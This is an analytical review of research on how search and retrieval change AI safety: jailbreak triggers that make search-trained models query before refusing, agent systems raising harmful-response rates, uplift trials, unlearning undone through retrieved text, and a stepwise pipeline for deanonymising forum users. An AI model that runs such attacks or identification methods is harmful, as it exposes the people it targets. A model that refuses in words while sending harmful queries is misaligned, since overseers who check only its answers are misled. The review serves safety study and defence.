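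It's tempting to conclude that unsafe queries cause harmful answers by bringing back harmful text. But the same pattern would appear if the queries had no effect. Suppose a model is careless about 50 of 100 requests and careful about the other 50. For the careless half, it writes an unsafe query 80% of the time and, independently, gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. For the careful half, both figures are 10%. Then

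$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{unsafe query}) = \frac{32 + 0.5}{40 + 5} \approx 72\%, \qquad P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no unsafe query}) = \frac{8 + 4.5}{10 + 45} \approx 23\%$$

Answers are three times as likely to be harmful after an unsafe search query, but only because the model writes such queries for requests it already handles less safely.

Using the same judge model to label both the queries and the responses may also have strengthened the correlation, because a tendency to label a subject as dangerous could raise both counts for that subject. The reported p-value of 0.01 also implies that the correlation rests on only about ten data points.

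Blocking unsafe queries is a better test of whether they cause harmful answers. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the trained 7B agent's harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. This suggests that unsafe queries account for only a small part of the harmful answers, at least when the agent searches Wikipedia with BM25. The effect could be larger on the open web, where an unsafe query is more likely to find usable instructions.

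### Training a model to search

Developers often improve search agents through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. For ordinary questions, this rewards searching often and writing queries that stay close to the question. The reward does not discourage the model from doing the same with a harmful request.

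Training for accuracy doesn't always make an agent less safe. In Zhan and colleagues' results, the effect depended on the training algorithm. Training with PPO, a common algorithm, made the 7B agent more harmful, as the table above shows. With GRPO, the rate on StrongREJECT fell from 27.3% to 20.0%, although accuracy on ordinary questions improved about as much as with PPO. The GRPO set-up penalised the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, which may have preserved more of its refusals.

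In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) looked at the queries themselves. They took Qwen and Llama models that already had safety training and trained them to search, again rewarding correct answers to harmless questions. They then gave the models harmful instructions from four benchmarks. A judge scored refusals, answers and individual queries from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. In some runs, a short trigger made the model search before it could refuse.

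| Model trained to search the web | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety | Query safety with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2 | 96.2 | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.1 | 91.0 | 64.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 22.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 96.0 | 97.8 | 51.0 | 31.5 |

The trigger scores for the two smaller models are averages over five versions of the trigger.

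Without the trigger, the models refused nearly as often as before the training, but many of their queries were still harmful. The 14B model scored 94.5 for refusal but 22.8 for query safety. It would look safe to anyone who checked only its final answers, even though it often sent harmful queries to Google. The study doesn't report matching query scores for the original models without the trigger, so it's unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the training.

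The trigger also lowered answer safety, from 92.5 to 74.3 for the 14B model and from 97.8 to 85.5 for the 32B model. Some models wrote several harmful queries in a row, asking for more detail each time. In one version of the trigger, the researchers had the model begin with a refusal and then search. Its refusal score stayed high, but its queries remained unsafe and its answers became less safe. Refusing in words and declining to search appear to be partly separate skills, as *Before Retrieval Begins* also found for tool calls.

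The abstract of Yang, Padarha and colleagues' paper states that search training reduced query safety by up to 68.6% relative to the original models. The published scores give that figure for a different comparison. With searches of a local copy of Wikipedia, the trained 7B model scored 72.3 without the trigger and 22.7 with its most effective version, and

$$\frac{72.3 - 22.7}{72.3} \approx 68.6\%$$

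This is the effect of the trigger on a model that has already been trained to search. Isolating the effect of the training requires applying the trigger to the original model too. With the trigger, the original Qwen-2.5-7B scored 37.0 and the original Llama scored 22.5. Averaged over the five triggers, the trained versions scored 32 to 33 for Qwen and 16 to 19 for Llama. The trained models therefore scored roughly 4 to 7 points lower, although the conditions may not match exactly.

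Yang, Padarha and colleagues found that training with GRPO widened the gap, and that query safety declined during training while accuracy on harmless questions rose. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well supported, but its size is much less certain than the headline figure makes it appear. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, found that their GRPO agent became safer. The two teams used different training settings, and Yang's team measured the safety of queries after a trigger, while Zhan's measured the safety of answers to ordinary harmful requests.

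### Deep research and science agents

Most of these experiments used small models in agents that the researchers built themselves. Yu and colleagues also tested Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent that could use a range of tools. It refused 79% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools and 88% for a web search agent. Operator differs from both in more than search, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

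Deep research products run the search loop many times and write a long report. In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), the language model QwQ-32B refused a request about obtaining illegal drugs and offered psychological support, while the research agent WebThinker wrote a report the user could act on.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, ran a much larger test, with 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, medicine and law. Deep research agents refused these questions much less often than standard language models did. The study scores each response as

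$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where *H* is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, and *R* is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. *E* and *N*, each from 1 to 4, rate how easily someone could carry out the response and how much it adds to what is already easy to find. An answer to a question of severity 4 with *E* = 3 and *N* = 2 scores 2.5, while a refusal scores 0.

The agents' average score was 32.3% higher than the standard models'. The agents may also differ from those models in training and instructions, so search may not explain the whole gap.

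The newest evidence comes from *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026), which tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, both on their own and inside five agent systems for scientific work. Each model had three attempts at every request, and a request counted as a failure if any attempt produced a harmful response. The table shows how many percentage points each agent system added to the failure rate when the researchers asked directly.

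| Agent system | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests by itself and on 72% inside DrugAgent. GPT-6-Luna was no worse inside any of the five systems than by itself. With 50 requests, each one accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences depend on both the model and the system around it.

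GPT-6-Luna did less well against an automated attack that rewords a request based on the model's earlier replies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests when the model worked alone and on 8% to 30% inside the agent systems. So even a model that handles direct requests safely can be easier to manipulate when it works as an agent.

A language model judged the responses, and Lee and colleagues call for experts to check whether the chemistry is correct. They also don't know which part of an agent system causes the increase, because these systems add instructions, scientific software and repeated calls to the model as well as search. Running the same agent with its search tool switched off, and again with a tool that returns only irrelevant pages, would show how much of the increase comes from retrieval.

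## How much dangerous knowledge retrieval adds

A harmful-response rate counts a dangerous answer the same whether the user could have found it on Google in a minute or would never have found it. The harm that retrieval does also depends on what a malicious user could manage without it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with a tool than with what they already have, usually an ordinary search engine.

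### Whether public text can add to the danger

The main objection appears in a footnote in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models trained without text on dangerous biology. If a model has to look up dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

This argument is about the model rather than the retriever, because a person who searches directly also benefits from a better retriever. It shows that better retrievers add little only if ordinary search engines already find the material easily.

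The usual reply is that access to information is different from the ability to use it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) worry that models reduce the time and skill a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. As a harmless example, everything someone needs to restore a church organ may be online, but it is spread over old manuals, forum posts and suppliers' catalogues, some of which contradict each other.

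Suppose the restoration takes ten separate pieces of information, and each search returns the right passage with probability *p*. If the restorer trusts every result, the chance of getting all ten right is

$$p^{10} = 0.8^{10} \approx 11\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

so a moderately better retriever makes success more than five times as likely. But a restorer who recognises a wrong passage can simply search again. That person gets all ten pieces either way, after an average of $10/0.8 = 12.5$ searches with the weaker retriever and $10/0.95 \approx 10.5$ with the better one. The sums assume that every search succeeds or fails independently. Even so, they suggest that better retrieval matters most to people who can't tell a good result from a bad one, which usually means novices.

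An experiment could decide between the objection and the reply by giving novices the same task, corpus and time, but varying the retriever and whether they have a language model. If a better retriever helped novices without a model, finding the information would be part of the problem. If only the model helped, the difficulty would more likely be in selecting and combining the information. If neither helped, the barrier would be something else, such as manual skill.

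### Models that lack dangerous knowledge

Retrieval is a particular problem for developers who try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. One approach is unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge after training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in its outputs, and finds that feasible methods don't fully achieve either.

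Even perfect removal might not be enough. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, introduced the argument that removed knowledge can return through the prompt, because language models can learn from text they are given. Suppose a developer removes everything about tigers from a model that still knows about cats, stripes and size. A user who explains that a tiger is a big striped cat has given the model enough to reason about tigers again. The developer could remove stripes too, but then the model would get worse at answering questions about zebras. In symbols,

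$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

where *M* is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ the input that concerns the removed knowledge. With the right prompt, the two models give much the same output.

In the tiger example, the user has to know what is missing. A retriever weakens this requirement because it can supply the explanation to a user who knows only what to ask about. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate their argument but don't test it, while *Deep Ignorance* reports an experiment.

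O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text for biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the ones that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

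The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it got about 50% right, where guessing gives 25%. But always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so they also built two stricter tests. The first kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and the filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered one. The second had the model rate each answer without seeing the others, for 1,076 questions, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not appear to decline. They also resisted relearning the missing biology during further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

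Filtering failed to protect against dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the matching abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing, made models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the model further on the subject that had been filtered out.

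Supplying the right abstract every time is equivalent to having a perfect retriever. With a real one that finds the right passage for a share *p* of questions, a model's accuracy would be roughly

$$A = p\,A_{\text{open}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{closed}}$$

where $A_{\text{open}}$ is its accuracy with the passage and $A_{\text{closed}}$ its accuracy without. If filtering lowers $A_{\text{closed}}$ by *d* points and leaves $A_{\text{open}}$ unchanged, the remaining protection is $(1-p)\,d$. Suppose *d* is 25 points. At DPR's top-5 score on AdvBench-IR (34%), about 16 points of protection would remain, and at LLM2Vec's (82%), about 5. The scores come from a different task, so the exact numbers mean little, but a better retriever should undo more of what filtering achieves.

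The experiment measures the models' ability to answer, not their willingness, because they had not been trained to follow instructions. Models with safety training can still refuse, although they give far more harmful answers when the answer is in the prompt. Each question also concerned a single finding, and the researchers designed it to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract, so someone who already has the abstract hardly needs the model. It is unclear whether a filtered model could combine dozens of retrieved passages into a workable plan, the task where uplift is most likely according to the reply to the public-availability objection.

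### Trials with people

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with tasks in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

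The researchers had expected 40% of the model group and 19% of the internet group to succeed. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and it could easily have missed a real effect. The model group did get further through most of the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

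Both groups in the trial had the same search engines, so the trial compares searching with a language model to searching without one and doesn't isolate the effect of the retriever. The group with models searched the internet less, which suggests that the models partly replaced the search engine. If the models ran their own searches, any benefit from those searches can't be separated from the benefit of the models' explanations and comments on participants' photographs.

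Some details suggest that better search would have had limited benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because technique is easier to learn from a video than from text. In the DNA assembly task, people with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones about as often. The models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

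Models helped much more on problems that people could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered about 5% of difficult biology questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with language models. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

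The advantage disappeared on one of the eight sets of tasks, in which every participant received the key scientific paper. People with models scored 0.534, and people without them scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper supplied, participants mainly had to read rather than search. If so, much of the models' help on the other sets may have come from finding the right source, which a good retriever could do by itself.

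However, this result only weakly supports that idea, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, some models refused to help, and the models did not receive the paper. Other results from the study suggest that finding sources was only part of the benefit. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose information retrieval. Zhang and colleagues think correcting errors may explain more of the improvement than either.

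In the largest of these trials, Gupta and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, had 527 teams of non-experts write plans for attacks instead of answering questions or doing laboratory work. Teams started with either an unreleased language model or an ordinary search engine, and some of the search-engine teams later revised their plans with the model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which teams had used the model.

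The study counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least 10% of the score's range for both new and revised plans, and the difference was statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did after Amazon changed the model's training and content filter. Biology showed the least uplift. Because the standard is strict, the model may still have helped with plans that didn't meet it.

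The experts also judged that the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate for 69% of the chemical plans, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. So expert-level instructions did not guarantee a better plan than a search engine allowed, at least by this standard, and this supports the public-availability objection. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

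Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on planning biological attacks. The trial found no significant difference between teams with only the internet and teams that also had a language model, but it had only 15 teams and used models from 2023. Even the models in Hong and Zhang's trials date from 2025, and newer ones may help more.

### The same model with and without search

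A more direct way to measure what retrieval adds is to switch a model's search tool on and off. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk in OpenAI's earlier work. They then estimated how dangerous gpt-oss, OpenAI's freely downloadable model, could become if someone modified it. They attribute most of the improvement on biology to removing the model's refusals and adding a browser, so the effect of search is hard to separate from the effect of removing refusals.

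In cybersecurity, browsing made little difference. The modified model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts at hacking challenges, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The researchers had blocked pages with solutions, and most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and similar problems that looking up facts doesn't solve. Search probably helps more when the model lacks a fact than when it has to work through a problem by trial and error.

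Blocking pages that contain answers makes sense for testing a model's own ability, but it can hide how much the retriever contributes. OpenAI also blocked some sources in a biology test on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so that models with a browser couldn't look up the answers. A malicious user would have no such restriction. To measure how much retrieval adds, testers would need to run the same model with search on and off, with refusals removed in both cases, and report results with and without the sources blocked.

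### Which corpus the retriever searches

The value of a better retriever also depends on how well people can already search the same text. On the open web, commercial search engines are already good at finding pages when the user knows what to ask for, so a better retriever would mainly help with less direct queries, like those in BRIGHT.

Access is the first obstacle with paywalled papers, because a retriever can't return a passage that isn't in its index. An ordinary search may lead only to the abstract, while the details are in the full text. A subscription or a pirated copy therefore helps a user more than better ranking does. But once someone has thousands of full papers, a retriever that can find the one relevant paragraph saves a lot of reading.

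A better retriever could add the most in private archives and leaked collections, which public search engines don't usually cover. The alternative is often a basic keyword search or reading the files one by one. The files may be badly labelled and full of internal jargon, and they lack the links between pages that web search engines use to rank results. Jargon is less of an obstacle for a dense retriever, which doesn't depend on exact wording. The same ability makes it easier to search stolen personal and company data.

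This ranking of corpora is an inference, because none of the trials above varied the corpus or the retriever. The AdvBench-IR test resembles a search through a private archive, but it doesn't measure what a person could do with the passages.

Wallace and colleagues describe a troubleshooting test for which experts wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. Researchers could run a safer experiment by putting harmless procedures of this kind in a private corpus, giving novices either BM25 or an LLM-based retriever, and comparing how many problems each group solves.

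Even a large effect in such an experiment would apply to few people, because most malicious users have no private archive to search. A better retriever for the open web may help each malicious user less, but it is available to far more of them.

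## Searching for people and confidential records

Some malicious users want information about a particular person, such as who writes under a pseudonym, where a former partner lives now, or what a colleague earns. The answer is often in text they are free to open, and is protected only by the work it would take to find it, which better search reduces.

### Practical obscurity

American lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. The U.S. Supreme Court used the phrase in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about the criminal histories, or "rap sheets", that the FBI kept on over 24 million people. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organised crime. They wanted only what was already on public record, such as arrests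 and convictions, and argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in facts that courts and police had already disclosed.

The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses, archives and police stations around the country and one computerised summary, even though someone could in principle have gathered the same facts from the scattered records. It found that a compilation can affect a person's privacy more than its separate pieces do. It also noted that readers can often recognise the people in a record even without their names.

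A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, one in 2,000 is a vet and one in 500 keeps bees. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both is

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{500} = 0.1$$

so an anonymous writer who mentions both is probably the only one in town. The same happens with real data. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and gender were together enough to single out 87% of the US population, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

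The 1989 ruling covers only what a government agency must release under the Freedom of Information Act. It doesn't stop anyone from compiling public records themselves, so it offers little protection once compiling them becomes easy.

### Finding a record by description

A vet who keeps bees is fairly hard to find by keyword search if her posts don't name her job or hobby. She may never write "vet" or "beekeeper", only that a Labrador swallowed a sock at work and that she lost a queen over the winter. A BM25 keyword search for "vet who keeps bees" would return articles on honeybee diseases. A dense retriever could find her posts even though they share no words with the description.

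It would still have trouble combining them, because each embedding covers one passage, and the Labrador and the queen are mentioned in different posts, perhaps years apart. A searcher can get around this by having a language model summarise everything an account has posted and then searching the summaries.

BehnamGhader and colleagues did not test retrievers on personal information, which they list as a limitation of their study. They warn that instruction-following retrievers could pick out home addresses and other private details from large collections. Their test with detailed queries suggests this concern is justified, because Promptriever distinguished between similar passages, and a description of a person, like those queries, is a list of conditions. However, the passages in that test described methods rather than people.

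### Collecting personal data and preparing fraud

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether web access makes language models more useful for attacks on individuals. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash three tasks: collecting contact details, writing social media posts in someone else's name, and writing phishing emails tailored to the recipient. The models had no web access, Google search alone, or Google search plus the ability to open pages and follow links.

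For the contact details, the models started with only the names of ten universities. They had to list the computer science professors and find each one's email address, phone number, office and web page. For the posts, they received the names and universities of 50 professors and a claim to promote. For the emails, they received only the recipient's address.

| Result | GPT-4o, no web | GPT-4o, web | Claude, no web | Claude, web |
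|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct contact details (average per type) | 175.2 | 497.4 | 348.4 | 535.6 |
| Posts judged authentic | 75.5% | 93.9% | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| Participants who would click the phishing link | 10.0% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 26.7% |

The first row averages over five types of detail, so Claude found about 2,680 correct details on 612 professors. Except for names, Kim and colleagues counted a detail as found if any of five attempts got it right. This makes the models look more useful to an attacker than they are, since an attacker wouldn't know which attempt to trust. Collecting one person's details took an average of nine seconds and cost about two cents.

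Most of this improvement came from reading pages. With search alone, the models received only Google's short excerpts, which often mixed up the phone numbers and offices of several professors. Only the versions that could open pages did well at finding the names of professors' students. The search engine was the same throughout, so the study doesn't show what a better retriever would add.

Three language models judged whether the posts were authentic. They agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time, but nobody compared the posts with anything the professors had written. The figures in the table are for the harmless claim that people should do research in AI. When GPT-4o had to claim that language models are highly secure against misuse, the judges rated 73.5% of its posts authentic when it had web access and 40.8% when it didn't.

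The phishing results come from a survey of 60 people, who each read emails written for them and said what they would do. For Claude, the gain from web search was three people. Of the 60 participants, 28 (46.67%) said they would click on the most effective version, an email that appeared to come from another organisation. The study's abstract presents this share as an increase, reporting that agents "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%. People may behave differently with a real inbox. Lermen and colleagues cite a study by Heiding and colleagues in which agents researched their targets online and wrote emails that drew clicks about as often as those of human experts.

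How well the emails fit their targets depended on what was online. Up to 41% of participants who worked outside universities found nothing accurate about themselves in an email written with web search. Among researchers, whose universities publish their projects and interests, the figure was at most 12%.

Web access also weakened refusals, as it did in the agents that Yu and colleagues tested. All three models refused to write emails asking for money or login details when they had no web access. Once they had it, GPT-4o and Claude wrote the emails in most cases, while Gemini still refused.

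### Identifying anonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues tried the harder task of identifying the people behind anonymous accounts. They took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and used a language model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1 to $4 per profile.

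These users had never tried to hide, so the agent would probably identify fewer people who do. A smaller test used people whose identities had been withheld. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of the 33, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but couldn't confirm this.

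The agent relied on a commercial search engine, so Lermen and colleagues couldn't tell how much the search itself had contributed. They therefore built a second system with separate steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, and the retriever returns the accounts closest to the target.
3. A language model reads this shortlist and picks the most likely match.
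4. A language model rates how convincing the match is, so that the system can stay silent when in doubt.

They tested it on three tasks. In the first, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. In the second, they split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and the system had to find each user's later part among 10,000 candidates. In the third, the system saw only the film reviews of 9,781 Reddit users and had to match each user's reviews in one large community with the same user's reviews in smaller ones.

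The table shows the percentage of users it matched correctly in the first two tasks when it answered only if it was confident. At 90% precision, 90 out of 100 of its answers are right, and at 99%, 99 out of 100 are.

| System | Hacker News, 90% | Hacker News, 99% | Reddit, 90% | Reddit, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method without embeddings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Embedding search only | 26.3 | 4.4 | 38.3 | 16.0 |
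| Search and a model that picks | – | – | 47.8 | 20.3 |
| Full system | 54.2 | 45.1 | 67.3 | 38.4 |

### What the embedding search contributed

At 99% precision on Hacker News, embedding search alone matched about 43 people, while the full system, which added models to check the candidates, matched about 445. These models read only the 100 accounts that the retriever had selected for each person. This shortlist reduced the number of pairs to compare from about 88 million (987 profiles against 89,000 accounts) to 98,700.

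On Reddit, embedding search ranked the correct account first for about 60% of users and in the top 15 for about 80%. But its similarity scores were hardly better than chance at separating users who had a match from those who had none, so an attacker without a model to check the results would get many false matches.

The shortlist also limits what the checking models can achieve. If *c* is the share of users whose account reaches the shortlist and *v* the share of those that the models go on to match, the system identifies a share $R = c\,v$ of all users. For Reddit at 90% precision,

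$$v = \frac{0.673}{0.80} \approx 0.84$$

A retriever that raised *c* to 0.90 would raise *R* from 67% to about 76% if the additional accounts were as easy to confirm as the rest. They would probably be harder to confirm, because their summaries resemble the target less. An attacker could instead keep the old retriever and pay for a longer shortlist.

Lermen and colleagues didn't compare retrievers. For Reddit they used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which scores far below the current leaders on MTEB, so this kind of identification doesn't require the best retriever available. The table also doesn't isolate the value of embeddings, because even the "search only" system depended on a language model to write the summaries.

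People who post more are much easier to match. In the test with film reviews, at 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had discussed a single film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under a pseudonym. This is well supported for someone who posts a lot and whose name is on a list that the attacker already has. In practice, most accounts will have no match on the list. The researchers estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still identify at least 9% of those at 90% precision. Precision in this case is

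$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi) N}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of accounts with a match, *T* and *F* are the shares of those that the system matches correctly and wrongly, and *N* is the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway. With $\pi = 0.0001$ and $T = 0.09$, precision reaches 90% only if *N* is below about one in a million. The researchers tested about 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the system named nobody for any of them, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700, and then fewer than 2% of its answers would be right.

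### Files shared too widely at work

Obscurity protects files inside companies too. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, uses a company's documents to answer questions. According to Microsoft, it shows employees only material they already have permission to view. But permissions are often broader than anyone intended. A manager who wants six people to read a draft may share it with a whole department because that is quicker. The file then stays open to hundreds of employees who don't know it exists.

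Microsoft (2026) warns in a guide to how it manages Copilot internally that the assistant searches all of an organisation's data almost instantly, so "security through obscurity" is no longer enough. Suppose an employee asks what a coming reorganisation means for her team. An overshared file called "Heron v3" lists planned redundancies but never mentions a reorganisation. A retriever that searches by meaning could still find the file, and the assistant could quote it in its answer. This employee wasn't looking for confidential information, but someone else could ask outright for colleagues' salaries or disciplinary records.

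Microsoft (2025) writes in an announcement of a partner training session that IT departments often have to slow or pause the rollout of Copilot when employees accidentally see confidential data. Microsoft sells the tools it recommends for this problem, and the statement doesn't show how common such cases are.

A better retriever is only part of the cause of this kind of exposure. Microsoft says the same permission settings apply to Copilot and the rest of Microsoft 365, so employees could already open an overshared file before Copilot was introduced. If the file is called "Salaries 2026", an employee who types "salaries" into an ordinary search box will find it, so the main problem is the permission and better ranking adds little. Better ranking matters more for files like "Heron v3", which keyword search would miss. If the company corrects the permissions, neither file will appear, however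 good the retriever is.

Better retrieval is likely to do more lasting harm to people who rely on a pseudonym than to a company that can change who may open its files. Public posts are meant for everyone to read, so they have no access permissions to correct. Search engines can remove some personal pages from their results, but that doesn't affect someone who has downloaded a forum's archive and searches it with their own retriever.

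## Safeguards in the corpus, the query and the retriever

An operator can remove harmful passages from the corpus, block malicious queries, or change how the retriever ranks. Unlike safety training in the generator, these safeguards also work when a person reads the results directly.

### Filtering the corpus

The operator can run a classifier over the text before indexing it, or delete passages that someone reports. A passage that isn't in the index can't appear in the results, however good the retriever is.

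The trouble is that a filter has to catch nearly every passage with the answer. Suppose 50 passages each contain the answer to a malicious query, and the filter removes each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

A better retriever is more likely to find a survivor. If *r* is the chance that the retriever ranks a surviving passage in its top five, the chance that at least one passage survives and gets there is

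$$1 - (1 - 0.05\,r)^{50}$$

In tests by BehnamGhader and colleagues, DPR ranked the matching passage in the top five for 34% of malicious queries, and LLM2Vec did so for 82%. Using these rates as *r* gives 58% for DPR and 88% for LLM2Vec.

These figures depend heavily on assuming that the passages are independent. If the 50 passages were copies of one text, the filter would catch all of them or none, and the chance of at least one getting through would be only 5%. Real collections contain both copies and separate accounts, so the true figure is somewhere in between. To reduce the chance to 5% for 50 independent passages, the filter would need a catch rate of 99.9%.

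A filter that strict would also remove a lot of harmless text. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would remove about 200,000 of the 20 million Wikipedia passages that An and colleagues used, and many of those would probably concern medicine, chemistry or computer security. The strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used on training text discarded more than 8% of documents.

The timing of the filter also matters. An instruction to heat a mixture for ten minutes and let it cool could come from a recipe for jam or for an explosive. A classifier is more likely to tell the two apart if it checks whole documents before the software splits them into passages.

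Even a perfect filter for harmful passages would not remove all the risk, because harmless passages on a request's topic can also make some generators less likely to refuse.

### What web search engines do

Web search companies have dealt with harmful and unwanted results for decades, using measures that vary in strength. They remove some material from the index altogether, most clearly images of child sexual abuse, but also pages that are the subject of valid copyright complaints.

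For personal data, search engines use a narrower measure called delisting. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Spanish man's complaint about old newspaper notices of his debts. It decided that people can, under certain conditions, have a search engine stop showing such pages in searches for their name. The newspaper can keep the page online, and other queries can still lead to it, but delisting restores some practical obscurity by making the page harder to find.

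Demotion keeps a page in the index but lowers its rank. Google does this to sites that receive many valid copyright complaints, and the safety score in ShieldRAG has a similar effect on toxic passages. Demotion probably works better when a person is searching than when software is, because software can go through far more results.

Search engines often show a helpline above the results for searches about suicide. The notice doesn't remove any results, so showing it to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm. A student writing an essay on suicide prevention, for example, can ignore it.

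Search companies publish counts of the pages they remove, but these counts don't show how many people found the same material elsewhere. The precedents show that selective removal is practical on a very large scale. They are weaker evidence that removal would stop a determined user from finding a technical answer, because most of these measures protect particular people or rights holders.

### Checking the query

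An operator can also put a classifier in front of the retriever to flag malicious queries. Its main problem is that malicious queries are rare. Suppose a service receives ten million queries, of which 0.1% are malicious, and the classifier detects 95% of the malicious ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 9,500 malicious queries and 99,900 harmless ones, so its precision (the share of flagged queries that are malicious) is

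$$\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500 + 99{,}900} \approx 9\%$$

More than nine in ten of the people the filter blocks have done nothing wrong, so detecting every malicious query would barely improve its precision. To raise precision to 50%, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.095%, less than a tenth of the original rate.

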